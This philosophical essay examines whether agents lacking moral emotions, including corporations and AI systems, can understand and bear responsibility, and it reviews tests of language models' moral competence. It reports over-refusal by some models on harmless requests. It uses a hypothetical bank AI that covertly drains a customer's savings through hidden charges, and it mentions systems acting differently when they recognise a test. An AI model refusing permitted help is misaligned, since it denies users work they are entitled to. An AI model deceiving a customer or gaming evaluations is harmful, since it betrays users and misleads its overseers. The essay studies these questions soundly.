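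They treat guilt the same way. A guilty person believes she is to blame for something because she showed ill will or too little regard. She keeps thinking about it, feels sad and regretful, and blames herself. She is disposed to accept harsh treatment, to compensate the people she hurt and to change her ways. She also finds these responses appropriate, and at least some of them aren't strategic. Her apology, for example, isn't just a way to calm everyone down.

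Suppose a leak from Acme's factory kills the fish in a river. Acme holds an inquiry, concludes that it was careless, and keeps the leak on the board's agenda. It accepts public criticism, pays the fishermen, and replaces its tanks. If it does this because it was at fault, and not merely because a lawsuit would cost more, it seems to be in a state that does much of what guilt does. Björnsson and Hess call such a state a "moral equivalent" of guilt, a term that leaves open whether the state is really guilt.

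Björnsson and Hess don't think it matters that a company lacks the felt quality of guilt. They grant that consciousness may help people bring together information from many sources, and that responsible agents probably need to do this. But a company can do it by circulating reports among its departments and directors. If a company can do everything that responsibility requires, they see no further need for the feeling.

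They argue that if corporations can have equivalents of beliefs and desires, they can also have equivalents of guilt and indignation. They aim to show that corporations could meet the requirement that moral agents have reactive attitudes, if it is correct, but they don't insist that it is.

LeBar (2019) emphasises that Björnsson and Hess have to show that the corporation itself has the relevant properties, not just its human members. This is harder for guilt than for policies. Perhaps Acme kept discussing the leak because its safety manager couldn't sleep, and paid the fishermen because two directors felt ashamed. Björnsson and Hess can reply that a person's decisions also depend on events inside her that aren't themselves decisions. But the safety manager is capable of real guilt, so Acme may be able to respond to moral reasons only because it employs people who have moral sentiments. If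 so, it isn't an example of an agent that responds to moral reasons without feeling. A better example would be a company whose procedures worked just as well when everyone who followed them was indifferent.

Björnsson and Hess mention other critics, including Deborah Tollefsen, who worries that a corporation can be moved by moral considerations without caring about them in the way that full moral agency requires. Michael McKenna doubts that real corporations are sensitive to a wide enough range of reasons. Björnsson and Hess think McKenna's worry is less serious than it looks, because a company can draw on its employees' intelligence and still make its own decisions. Their reply is plausible, but it makes the company's dependence on its employees more obvious.

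A critic might also say that guilt has to hurt. When the fishermen demand remorse, they may want Acme to suffer a little for what it did, and a company that has no experiences can't. This might make blaming Acme rather pointless, but it doesn't make it unfair. If blame can't hurt Acme itself, Acme has less to complain about than a person would. (Its employees and shareholders may have plenty to complain about.)

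Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that some readers will find their conclusion absurd and will see that as a reason to reject the functional account of moral agency. Those readers should say which part of guilt a corporation lacks and why responsibility requires it. If they answer that a corporation lacks the feeling of guilt, they still need to explain why responsibility requires that feeling.

### Five cases

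The table applies each requirement to Jack, Spock, the headteacher, a severely depressed person who feels nothing, and a corporation. "Full" means that the agent's lack of feeling doesn't reduce its responsibility, though something else might. "Less than full" could mean partial responsibility or none. The verdicts are reconstructions, except for Russell's verdict on Jack and the verdict on corporations from Björnsson and Hess.

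| Case | Strong requirement | Degree view | Developmental view | Substitution view | Functional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Less than full | Partial | Less than full | Less than full | Less than full |
| Mr Spock | Less than full | Partial | Less than full | Full | Full if he has an equivalent of guilt |
| Headteacher after her stroke | Less than full | Partial | Full for wrongs she learned to recognise | Full if what she has kept does the work of feeling | Full if she has an equivalent of guilt |
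| Severely depressed person | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Corporation | Less than full | Partial | Less than full | Full if its procedures do the work of feeling | Full if it has an equivalent of guilt |

Jack falls short on every view because, as Russell describes him, his only substitute for moral sentiments is an interest in avoiding punishment and other people's anger. If he trained himself to ask how each of his actions would affect people, and came to treat the answers as reasons, he would have the same status as Spock on the substitution view.

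Spock is a difficult case for the degree view. On this view, Jack is less responsible because he is less able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, but Spock is stipulated to be good at both. A defender can still call Spock only partially responsible, which looks arbitrary, or admit that he is fully responsible and so accept the substitution view as well.

The developmental view is stricter than the substitution view about Spock and the corporation, because neither has ever felt anything. It oddly implies that a company with excellent procedures is less responsible than a headteacher who relies on what she learned before her stroke. The view was meant to describe how human beings learn, and there is no obvious reason to apply it to agents that learn differently.

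All five requirements give the same result for the depressed person if she keeps the capacity for moral sentiments while she is ill. Many people with depression feel far too much guilt, but some feel numb. Russell distinguishes being deprived of particular reactive attitudes, even systematically, from being constitutionally unable to have attitudes of that kind. Jack is constitutionally unable to have them, but the depressed person seems only to be deprived of them, since she felt guilt before her illness and probably will again.

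The distinction is less secure than it looks. If she is capable of guilt because treatment would restore it, then Jack would also be capable of guilt if someone invented a drug that gave it to him. A defender could say that she has the capacity and her illness blocks it, whereas Jack would have to acquire it. That sounds right for a depression that lasts three months, but after 30 years it would be much harder to say whether she still had the capacity at all.

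Depression can also excuse her by weakening her self-control. That might excuse leaving a friend's letters unanswered, but it wouldn't explain months of secret withdrawals from a landlady's account. Brink suggests denying an excuse to people who are responsible for their own incapacity, such as someone who chose to stop taking the medication that kept her well.

### Telling a substitute from an imitation

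If some agents can do without moral sentiments, we need a way to distinguish them from agents that have merely learned to sound moral. Sinnott-Armstrong's priming task can't do this, because it tests for the quick negative reaction that most people have to words like "murder". Spock would probably fail it, however well he understood murder. Failing the task could show that an agent lacks the usual human mechanism, but not that nothing else serves the same function.

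A better test is to take away what an imitator relies on by presenting an unfamiliar wrong that nobody points out. An agent that has only learned what people say about familiar wrongs should do badly on this test. If Spock notices by himself that a new duty roster always gives the dangerous jobs to the officer who never complains, he is doing more than applying a list of rules.

We need a separate test for motives. Greenspan's young man may behave perfectly as long as good behaviour benefits him, so we would have to know what he does when it doesn't. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes a standard for companies that would help here. A company is sincere if its words or actions are meant to express certain values and those values, as they function in practice, guide what it says or does. Acme's apology would be an imitation if the company apologised whenever its lawyers thought it useful, whether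 or not it was at fault. Acme would give better evidence of something like guilt if it discovered an old leak that nobody else could trace and paid for the damage.

A clever imitator may pass these tests because it realises that someone is watching, and a real substitute for moral emotions may sometimes fail them, as guilt does. The tests also cannot persuade someone who defines understanding as including feeling, since that person would still consider an agent that passed every test an imitation. But someone who requires moral sentiments because of what they enable people to do should accept good performance under varied conditions as evidence that an agent can do the same things without them.

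### What counts as full responsibility

If responsibility has degrees, one can accept both the strong requirement and the degree view, as Russell apparently does. Together they imply that Jack is partly responsible.

What the strong requirement implies depends on what "fully" means. If full responsibility is the highest possible degree, hardly anyone has it, since most people are sometimes slow to notice that they have hurt someone. It would then be true but unimportant that Jack lacks it too. If full responsibility is instead the threshold for ordinary blame, the strong requirement implies that nobody without moral sentiments ever reaches that threshold.

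American criminal courts mostly treat defendants as either responsible or not, so someone barely above the threshold is as open to conviction as someone far above it. Brink admits that this is somewhat arbitrary, and argues that the threshold shouldn't be very low, since many people think it is worse to punish too much than too little. Outside court, people can adjust their blame more finely. Brink contrasts refined morality, which can take a keen sense of other people's needs and signals, with the basic morality of honesty, fidelity, restraint and fair play. He thinks that recognising basic wrongs takes more modest abilities. Under the strong requirement, Jack can't be fully responsible for a theft but not for a tactless joke, because his responsibility must be the same for everything he does.

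Tom, an ordinary insensitive man, feels dreadful whenever he realises he has hurt someone, but he rarely realises it, and he forgets the lesson by the next day. Jack feels nothing, but suppose that through long practice he now notices more than Tom does and behaves better. If responsibility depends on the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, Jack is more responsible than Tom. This is a difficulty for the strong requirement, which rules out full responsibility for Jack but not for Tom.

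Russell could defend this by saying that fully appreciating a moral norm partly consists in having the right feelings when someone breaks it. Brink is wary of making appreciation a condition of responsibility. He notes that someone might recognise a fine wine without ever having tasted it, though perhaps only a person who has tasted it can appreciate it. He thinks a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing requires an agent to recognise wrongs, and perhaps to grade them roughly by seriousness, but he sees no clear need for anything much more demanding. If he is right, Jack's lack of appreciation is a loss to him, but it doesn't make it unfair to blame him for a theft he knew was wrong and could have avoided.

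## Whether an artificial system without emotions could understand responsibility

Suppose the landlady lets her bank's artificial system manage her accounts. The bank has told it to earn as much in fees as it can. It moves her savings into an expensive fund and lists the charges among her regular bills, where she is unlikely to notice them. In its planning notes, it predicts that she will be distressed if she finds out. When she asks it about theft, trust or guilt, it gives better answers than most people would, but it has never felt anything.

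The lodger did much the same, but he has feelings of some kind. Many philosophers think this difference is decisive. Some say that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning capable of pleasure and pain. Others say that it must be phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. Neither requires a capacity for moral sentiments, since a mouse presumably feels pain but not remorse. So an argument that moral agents must be sentient could exempt the bank's system without showing that moral agents must be capable of guilt. But if moral agents needn't be conscious, and moral sentiments have to be felt, then premise (3) is false.

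### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that such a being could not be a moral agent, although it would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, all without sympathy or guilt. She argues the same of algorithms, which already do some of the things people do.

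Véliz's main argument is that something without feelings cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. She thinks that what we call its values are items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weight. If a robot offers to help someone who is struggling with heavy shopping, she says, the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Similarly, a zombie that has never felt pain may step off your foot when you say that it hurts, but she doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave.

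The foot example is unconvincing as it stands, because people born unable to feel physical pain presumably step off other people's feet for the same reason as everyone else. Véliz can reply that they have suffered in other ways. She doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, and points out that someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman's labour pains. Perhaps a little experience is enough to start from, as someone who has tasted a lemon can roughly imagine the taste of a lime. Someone who has never tasted anything can't imagine it, but could still know that lime juice curdles milk. Similarly, it isn't obvious that moral agents need to imagine pain rather than just know what it does to people.

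Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. An algorithm that finds vulnerable people for worthless for-profit colleges cannot decide to look for more ethical work. That was true of the narrow programs she was discussing. People can now change a language model's decision by giving it a reason in ordinary words, and it may even decline a task, though this doesn't show that it cares about the reason. Reprogramming is no longer the only way to change what a system does, so that can't be what distinguishes a reason from an instruction.

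She considers the objection that anything that functions exactly like a moral agent is one. She replies in part that rules are only rough substitutes for morality. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry, and it would refuse to vaccinate children. However many exceptions the programmer adds, a new case may need another. But a system without feelings needn't work from a list of rules. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, answers a similar argument by saying that if morality can't be written as rules, this is a problem with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

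Véliz is more worried that if people blame algorithms, those who design and use them will escape blame. The bank would presumably prefer that the landlady direct all her anger at its software. This is a reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence that the system isn't a moral agent. Blame can also be shared. If the bank had given a human clerk the same target and never checked his work, the landlady could reasonably blame them both.

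### Rodogno on colour and wrongness

Raffaele Rodogno's 2016 argument is closer to premise (3), because it concerns moral emotions and not just pain. According to Semler, Rodogno thinks people can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly only if they know how to judge when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares someone who lacks moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she could not grasp why some colours go with calmness and others with tiredness, because that depends on how the colours look.

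Semler replies that the woman doesn't lack the concept of red just because she misses a few inferences. She can learn that blue calms people, and she might work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. This reply works well for familiar colours, but less well if she has to choose between two new shades of green for a hospital ward, which a sighted person could do by looking. A system without moral emotions might be in a similar position when judging a new kind of wrong. It could compare the case with others it knows about, but it would have no reaction of its own to consult. So Rodogno's comparison gives some reason to expect more mistakes from such a system, but not to think it lacks the concept altogether.

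He also argues that people need emotions while growing up to learn what "wrong" means. Semler accepts that emotions are important in human moral learning but thinks another kind of agent might learn from examples or definitions instead.

### Semler's four capacities

Semler imagines that engineers ask philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent, which she defines as something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The engineers can give the robot any capacity except conscious experience. She asks whether the capacities that moral agency requires could exist without it. The robot's information must be available for memory and reasoning, which philosophers call access consciousness, but the robot needn't experience anything.

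The robot must first be able to act. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. Semler concludes that a being without consciousness could have beliefs and desires and so could act. These examples don't establish that conclusion, since the teacher's desire for a marker may count as a desire only because it serves something she does have feelings about. Semler considers this possibility and replies that even the teacher's ultimate goal may not have any feeling as part of it. That may be true, but the teacher is conscious, so her case cannot show that a being with no feelings at all could want something.

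A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which is why toddlers, who can act, aren't moral agents. The hardest case for Semler is the concept of pain. She distinguishes the first-person concept, which people get from being in pain, from the third-person concept, which they use when someone else is in pain. She thinks the third-person concept is enough to know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. This knowledge seems enough for most moral purposes. For example, a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can usually give her patients what they need if she knows that it is agonising and what will help.

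The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three abilities. In her example, a man can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander or a slower one that won't. He has to notice the injury, count it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it. Véliz thinks agents can change what they do in response to a reason only if they feel its pull. Semler replies that people sometimes decide by reasoning when they feel no pull, or when their feelings favor the wrong choice. If we discovered that feelings had played no part in someone's long series of good decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. This seems right, although she might have needed feelings to learn which reasons mattered.

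Neither Hills nor Sliwa makes moral understanding depend on feeling. Semler adds that people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz would reply that these people know what suffering is like from their own lives. Semler admits that her examples mostly involve conscious people, and that nothing now existing has moral understanding without consciousness, so she claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. That settles little, because neither side can point to a test case, but Véliz does need to explain why some acquaintance with pain makes so much else intelligible.

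A system might have all four capacities and still lack any motive to use them. Semler points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people always act for their own pleasure, and infers that moral motivation doesn't require feeling. But rejecting that theory doesn't show that people can act morally without feeling, since a firefighter who isn't seeking pleasure may still be moved by pity. Semler's better reply is that an unconscious agent could want other people to be well off, if a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action.

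Semler doesn't deny that empathy and guilt help people behave well. She even allows that *human* moral agency might require emotion, so her position is close to the substitution view. She also accepts that her argument won't persuade people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central role, as Strawson's and Shoemaker's do.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argued that AI systems had no mental states and very little moral competence. She did not think any artificial moral agent existed yet. Her evidence is from 2024 or earlier, when language models struggled with long multiplication, so we can infer little from it about current models.

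### A sense of justice without feeling

On the related question of citizenship, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a system could have what John Rawls called the two "moral powers" without being sentient, although they don't think current systems have either. Rawls, a political philosopher, held that people who have both powers count as full members of society for purposes of justice. The first is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of their own good. The second is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act *from* them and not merely in accordance with them.

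Understanding and applying principles seem to be purely cognitive tasks, but it is harder to say what acting from them means. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls needed to distinguish it from the other two. He was worried about people who cooperate only while it suits them, like a party that supports free elections only until it wins one. The problem is that the party's commitment won't last, and warmer feelings about democracy would help only if they made it last. On this reading, a system acts from principles of justice if it would keep to them across a wide range of circumstances, including when breaking them would benefit it. Researchers could test this by running the same vote many times, with the system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. They couldn't do this with a person, but a system might behave differently if it recognised the test.

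It seems that an agent can behave reliably without acting for the right reason. A cashier may never steal only because the till locks itself whenever she tries. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest several mechanisms that could serve the function feeling serves in humans, and one of them, a component that intercepts a system's forbidden actions, is very like that till. A man who is certain that God will strike him dead if he cheats is also reliably honest. Rawls might be satisfied with such people as fellow citizens, but if the landlady wants to know whether the bank's system has any regard for her, the reason for its honesty matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also point to research on the internal workings of language models, which might provide much better evidence than a record of good behaviour by showing which considerations cause a decision.

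A sceptic can still insist that a system without sentience doesn't *really* understand justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar compare this to saying that only sentient beings can have champagne and everyone else must settle for sparkling wine. They ask what real understanding would add. They think that if a system did its share of the work, kept to the rules and could argue about what was fair, it would be unjust to deny it a share of the proceeds for lacking something that made no difference to its cooperation.

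Feeling may make more difference to blame than to cooperation. If a friend betrays you, you may want him to feel bad, and a system without feelings can't feel bad, however good its sense of justice is. So someone could accept the argument about citizenship and still think that blame is addressed to beings who can feel remorse. But they would need to explain why it would be unfair to blame an agent that understood what it was doing and could have refrained.

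### AI agents and psychopaths

Journalists often compare AI systems to psychopaths, and Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, takes the comparison seriously. She compares AI agents that find the best means to a goal someone has given them with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive, and who may do well in business. According to Nerantzi, both lack moral emotions, are good at achieving their goals, and can imitate sympathy. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew many emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Language models also learn about emotions only through text.

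Nerantzi also explains how AI agents differ from psychopaths. Psychopaths are conscious human beings who can suffer and who choose their own goals. They are the kind of being that could have moral emotions, whereas she thinks AI agents lack them because they aren't sentient. The two may be even less alike, because research on empathy makes it doubtful that psychopaths lack these emotions. Psychopaths also act in their own interest, while the bank's system serves the bank. If developers trained a system to give weight to other people's interests, it would be quite unlike a psychopath even if it felt nothing.

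Criminal courts generally hold psychopaths responsible, but most writers on AI say that AI agents cannot be responsible, and they often mention the lack of moral emotions. Nerantzi argues that if this lack is a good reason to exempt AI agents, it is also a good reason to exempt psychopaths, so anyone who still blames psychopaths needs a different reason to exempt AI agents. She doesn't claim that anyone who blames psychopaths must also blame AI agents, because she thinks the capacities they share are necessary for responsibility but not sufficient.

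One could distinguish the psychopath from an artificial system without emotions by arguing that the psychopath has felt pain himself, so he knows what he is doing to his victims. But this argument replaces the requirement for moral sentiments with a requirement for the capacity to feel pain, which psychopaths share with mice. Véliz's remark that a sense of pleasure and pain is enough for moral competence might seem to support the argument, but she also thinks that moral emotions may be necessary and agrees with Levy that psychopaths aren't full moral agents.

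Nerantzi suggests that people who would hold both psychopaths and AI agents responsible care about outward behaviour and social usefulness, while those who would exempt both care about inner states. This doesn't fit attributionists such as Talbert, whom she includes among those who defend holding psychopaths responsible. Talbert blames the psychopath for judging that his victim's pain is no reason to stop, and a judgement is as much an inner state as an emotion is. An attributionist therefore can't blame the bank's system just for behaving badly, and has to ask whether it made any judgement about the landlady.

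### Understanding or deference

Everything the bank's system says about morality comes from what people have written and how its developers trained it, so it may seem to be like Eleanor, who took Mary's word that eating meat is wrong. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that artificial systems can in principle respond to moral reasons without being conscious, but that many would not be responsible because they rely on moral deference. Gudmunsen also thinks that designed systems generally lack autonomy, and suggests that artificial agents might have to evolve to become moral agents.

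People can learn from others without deferring to them. A law student gets most of her knowledge from books and lectures, but once she can argue a case that none of them covers, she isn't taking anyone's word for the answer. The system couldn't defer to human writing as a whole, because human writing includes speeches both for and against slavery. It would have given different answers if its developers had rewarded different ones, but that may not mean it defers to them, since JoJo would also have had different values if he had had a different father. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly argue that upbringing limits everyone's conception of the good, and that what matters is whether people can revise theirs.

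A better test is whether the system can find a mistake in what it has learned. Suppose it has learned from the bank's guidance that charging customers for unused accounts is fair, but it objects that many of these customers are in hospital. If nobody had suggested this objection, the system would be doing something Eleanor could not. But a system trained on so much text may have come across the same objection somewhere. Semler's thesis points out that researchers often can't see what a model was trained on, which makes it hard to know whether the model has gone beyond its training.

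The system may also depend on other people's feelings. Most people who wrote about betrayal had experienced it, and if Russell is right that feelings draw attention to what matters, their writing records what their feelings helped them notice. The system would then be rather like Jack after surgeons have copied the headteacher's moral knowledge into him. This suggests that somebody had to feel something for the system to know what it knows, but not that the system has to feel anything now. It could still be at a disadvantage with wrongs that nobody has experienced, such as a million copies of one program each telling a different person the same small lie.

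Even if the system relies on deference, that may not excuse it. If Eleanor believes on Mary's authority that eating meat is wrong and orders a steak anyway, she does what she thinks is wrong, and it seems reasonable to blame her. Deference seems to reduce the credit people deserve for doing right more than the blame they deserve for knowingly doing wrong. Nelkin would disagree if Eleanor could not understand Mary's reasons, but Eleanor could easily ask Mary to explain them.

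### Explaining responsibility, accepting it and being blamed

Three questions about the bank's system are easy to confuse but can have different answers: whether it can explain what responsibility is, whether it can hold itself responsible, and whether anyone can fairly blame it. Abbott might have explained guilt very well without being able to feel it. A scrupulous five-year-old may hold herself responsible for the rain at her sister's wedding, though nobody could fairly blame her. Wallace thinks others could fairly blame Mr Spock even though he can't blame himself.

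The table gives reconstructed answers for a system that reasons well about morality and has never felt anything.

| View | Can it explain responsibility? | Can it hold itself responsible? | Can others fairly blame it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong requirement | Yes, but without full understanding | No, it can only judge that it was at fault | Not fully |
| Degree view | Yes, but with a shallower understanding | Partly | Partly |
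| Developmental view | Yes, but without what feeling teaches | Not as someone who once felt guilt can | Not fully |
| Substitution view | Yes, with understanding if something else does the work of feeling | Yes, on the same condition | Fully, on the same condition |
| Functional view | Yes, with understanding if it has an equivalent of guilt | Yes, on the same condition | Fully, on the same condition |
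| Attributionism | Yes | Perhaps, but it doesn't need to | Yes, if its acts express its own judgements |

On all six views, the system can explain responsibility, because a good explanation only has to be accurate and relevant. The views differ on how much the system understands of what it explains. The bank's system may not meet the conditions in the table, since it predicted the landlady's distress and gave it no weight. But one bad act doesn't show that the system was unable to give her distress weight, just as one theft doesn't show that a thief is incapable of guilt.

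Whether the system can hold itself responsible depends on what that involves. Under the strong requirement it can't, because holding anyone responsible, according to Russell, takes moral sentiments. On the functional view, we should look at what the system does when it finds the hidden charges in its old records. If it tells the landlady, returns the money and changes how it treats her because it wronged her, and not because an audit is due, it has something that works like guilt. It shouldn't tell her it feels terrible, though. Semler notes that an artificial agent could express a kind of regret, such as a wish that things had gone differently, but could not genuinely express a feeling it doesn't have.

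It is also hard to say what "itself" refers to. Suppose the bank starts the system afresh every morning, and on Tuesday the system learns about Monday's charges from a log. It isn't clear whether the system is then admitting its own fault or reporting someone else's. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that the moral powers belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life, and they doubt that a system that runs for a few minutes could be a person. Guilt seems to need some persistence too. But companies accept responsibility for what they did before any of their present staff arrived, because their records and policies continue, so a system with a lasting memory and stable policies might do the same.

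Semler's thesis distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from those that are also responsible for doing so. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong even if she is too young to be responsible for it. Semler thinks that acting wrongly requires only the ability to act and some moral concepts, whereas responsibility also requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. So the landlady could be right that the system wronged her even if it would be a mistake to blame it.

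Semler thinks an artificial agent without feelings could be fully responsible, but people could not hold it responsible in all the usual ways, because they sometimes want the wrongdoer to feel bad. She would be happy for such an agent to work as a mechanic, but not as a military commander, because a commander who wrongly sends soldiers into a very dangerous battle should have to live with that decision.

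Brink and Nelkin's appeal to fairness depends largely on blame being a burden, but blame doesn't burden a system that feels nothing and has no interests. Semler assumes that only conscious beings have interests that others must respect, and accepts that we could therefore permissibly punish an artificial agent even for wrongs it didn't commit. If she is right, fairness to the system is no reason not to blame it. Blame could still be inaccurate, or pointless if the system couldn't understand the demand it had flouted. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would reject Semler's conclusion for any system with the two moral powers, because they think it would be a person with claims of its own. Such a system would have grounds to complain if the bank let it take all the blame.

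Attributionism seems to make it easiest to blame the system, since Talbert could say that by going ahead, the system judged the landlady's distress to be no reason to stop. But a satnav that sends lorries past a school doesn't judge that the children are unimportant. The bank's system is more plausibly making a judgement, because it predicted her distress and used that prediction in its plan. An attributionist also needs the judgement to be the system's own, and Véliz thinks that an algorithm's goals are never its own. If a human clerk would either protect the landlady's savings or drain them, depending on his orders, that shows he cares more about his job than about her. If the system would also do either, it is less clear that there is anything it cares about more than her, and its obedience may show only what the bank wanted.

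## What tests of current AI models show

Researchers have tested many language models on moral questions and have observed how some of them act. A model that understood morality but had no capacity for moral sentiments would refute premise (3), that moral understanding requires such a capacity. As with psychopaths, a refutation needs evidence of both the understanding and the missing capacity. A model may give good answers without understanding morality, and researchers usually assume, rather than test, that models feel nothing.

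### Good answers and good reasons

A model can give an acceptable answer for a bad reason. If a hospital asks a model which of two patients should get a kidney and it picks the sicker one, it may have chosen her because she is sicker, because her name came first, or because its training data included a nearly identical case. The hospital needs to know which, because a model that chose for either of the last two reasons could choose badly between the next two patients.

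Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), and researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in Nature. According to UAB, they argue that current tests don't prove that a model is morally competent. They think such proof would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave well reliably and at scale.

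Most existing tests assess only a model's verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or the public. Only 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging, as a sensible person would if a friend asked, "Was I wrong to shout at him?"

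Almost all the papers also used cases in which someone had already picked out what mattered. A two-sentence story about a man who finds a wallet when his rent is due, for example, leaves out the weather, the traffic and everything else he could have noticed. Russell thinks moral feeling helps people notice what matters, and cases like these can't show whether a model could do that without feeling. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gave models a stream of unfiltered information and left them to find the moral issues in it.

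Some later tests are more demanding. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) asked people and models to list the morally relevant facts of a case, connect them to reasons, and argue for a conclusion. Judges who didn't know who wrote each answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. The models did worse when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. However, there were only 12 cases, and the models date from April 2025.

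Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, reports a follow-up with 1,000 cases. This time, irrelevant detail had little effect on which facts the models picked out, and the models did better than humans, including philosophers. Lazar says that moral sensitivity in written cases "basically seems solved", but he acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

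This is evidence against one of Russell's reasons for requiring moral sentiments. Jack, who has none, was supposed to be bad at noticing moral considerations, but these models are very good at it. However, the researchers told the models to look for morally relevant facts, whereas nobody prompts Jack when his colleague goes quiet after a joke. Some people with psychopathic traits also recognise emotions normally once someone directs their attention to the eyes. So the result weakens premise (3) as a claim about what an agent can recognise when asked, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would notice unprompted.

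The models also seem able to explain what matters morally. For MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for assessing answers to moral problems, and the best models met about 60–70% of them, weighted by importance. Lazar and Menghang Zhu suspected that these results reflected the scoring more than the models' reasoning, because nobody had checked how well people would do. They asked models to write criteria from the same instructions the philosophers had received. The models' criteria scored as high as 89% against the philosophers' own.

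This is fairly strong evidence of moral understanding on Hills's account, which requires people to be able to explain why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. It would be stronger if researchers could be sure that the cases were new to the models. It could never be enough on Callahan's account, because she includes emotional engagement in moral understanding.

Lazar's group has also found weaknesses. In one experiment, it tested whether models' preferences were consistent with one another. If a model would rather save ten people than one, it should also favor saving ten more strongly than saving one when each is compared with, say, protecting a forest. The researchers built 100 sets of seven options, each option better than the last, and compared them with unrelated alternatives. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, against 10% for a model that had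 not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to know how bad these results are.

In another experiment, people asked AI models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, when helping would hurt nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often as they did when the rule deserved respect. They seem to treat a rule as binding whatever its purpose, a little like the prisoners who said that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished good rules from bad ones noticeably better. If none of these models feels anything, lack of feeling can't explain the difference. Lazar blames the way OpenAI trains its models.

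### Being bothered and finding a choice hard

Psychologists sometimes tell people about a family that eats its dead dog. Nobody in the story gets hurt, yet many people insist that the family did wrong, but they can't say why. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, and some take it as evidence that emotion drives moral judgement.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes a test of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, on stories about harmless but taboo acts. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people usually do and were less inclined to prevent them. How wrong they called an act could be predicted from how bothersome they called it, but not from how harmful they called it.

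In people, this pattern suggests that they feel disgust first and then judge the act wrong. A model could produce the same pattern without disgust, because people who call something revolting in writing often call it wrong too. So the experiment shows that a model can learn from text to judge as emotional people do. It isn't much evidence of moral understanding either, since someone who condemns harmless acts because they sound unpleasant may understand less about morality than someone who doesn't condemn them. The result therefore does little to support or weaken premise (3).

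This evidence is slightly more relevant to the functional view, which holds that a responsible agent needs a state that works the way guilt does, including by influencing what the agent does. In a second study, GPT-5 could act on a user's behalf. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them when asked directly. If anything in the model corresponded to being bothered, it did little to hold the model back. But the model always refused in a control case where the user was openly malicious.

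The researchers treat GPT-5's willingness to help as a failure to act on its moral judgement, but since the acts were harmless, the model may have been tolerant rather than inconsistent. A waiter who thinks it is wrong to eat veal will probably still serve it, because the choice is the customer's. GPT-5's refusal to help the malicious user fits this explanation.

In another experiment, researchers asked models how hard a choice was. People find it easy to choose between workers' safety and higher profits, because they hold safety sacred but not profit. They find it harder to choose between a better-paid job and a shorter commute. They struggle most when two sacred values conflict, as when a company can afford either to make its factory safer or to stop polluting. Such choices also distress them.

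For *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four models all three kinds of choice in April 2025, running each model 15 times. The models, like people, rated conflicts between sacred values (4.69 on average) as much harder than choices between safety and profit (2.30). But they rated conflicts between sacred values no harder than choices like the one between the two jobs (4.93), whereas people rate them harder. The models also chose between sacred values more decisively than people do.

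GPT-4o showed the human pattern in 13 of its 15 runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it in only one. This gap probably reflects differences in training rather than GPT-4o being distressed and Claude not. A lack of distress at giving up a sacred value therefore may not explain why the models found these conflicts no harder. Much newer models have since replaced both.

All these ratings are self-reports, and a model can produce a report of being bothered without being in any state that works like an emotion. Better evidence would have to come from studying its internal workings. Lazar raises the possibility that models' moral judgements depend on circuits that work like emotions, and asks whether this would count in favour of sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement depends on feeling.

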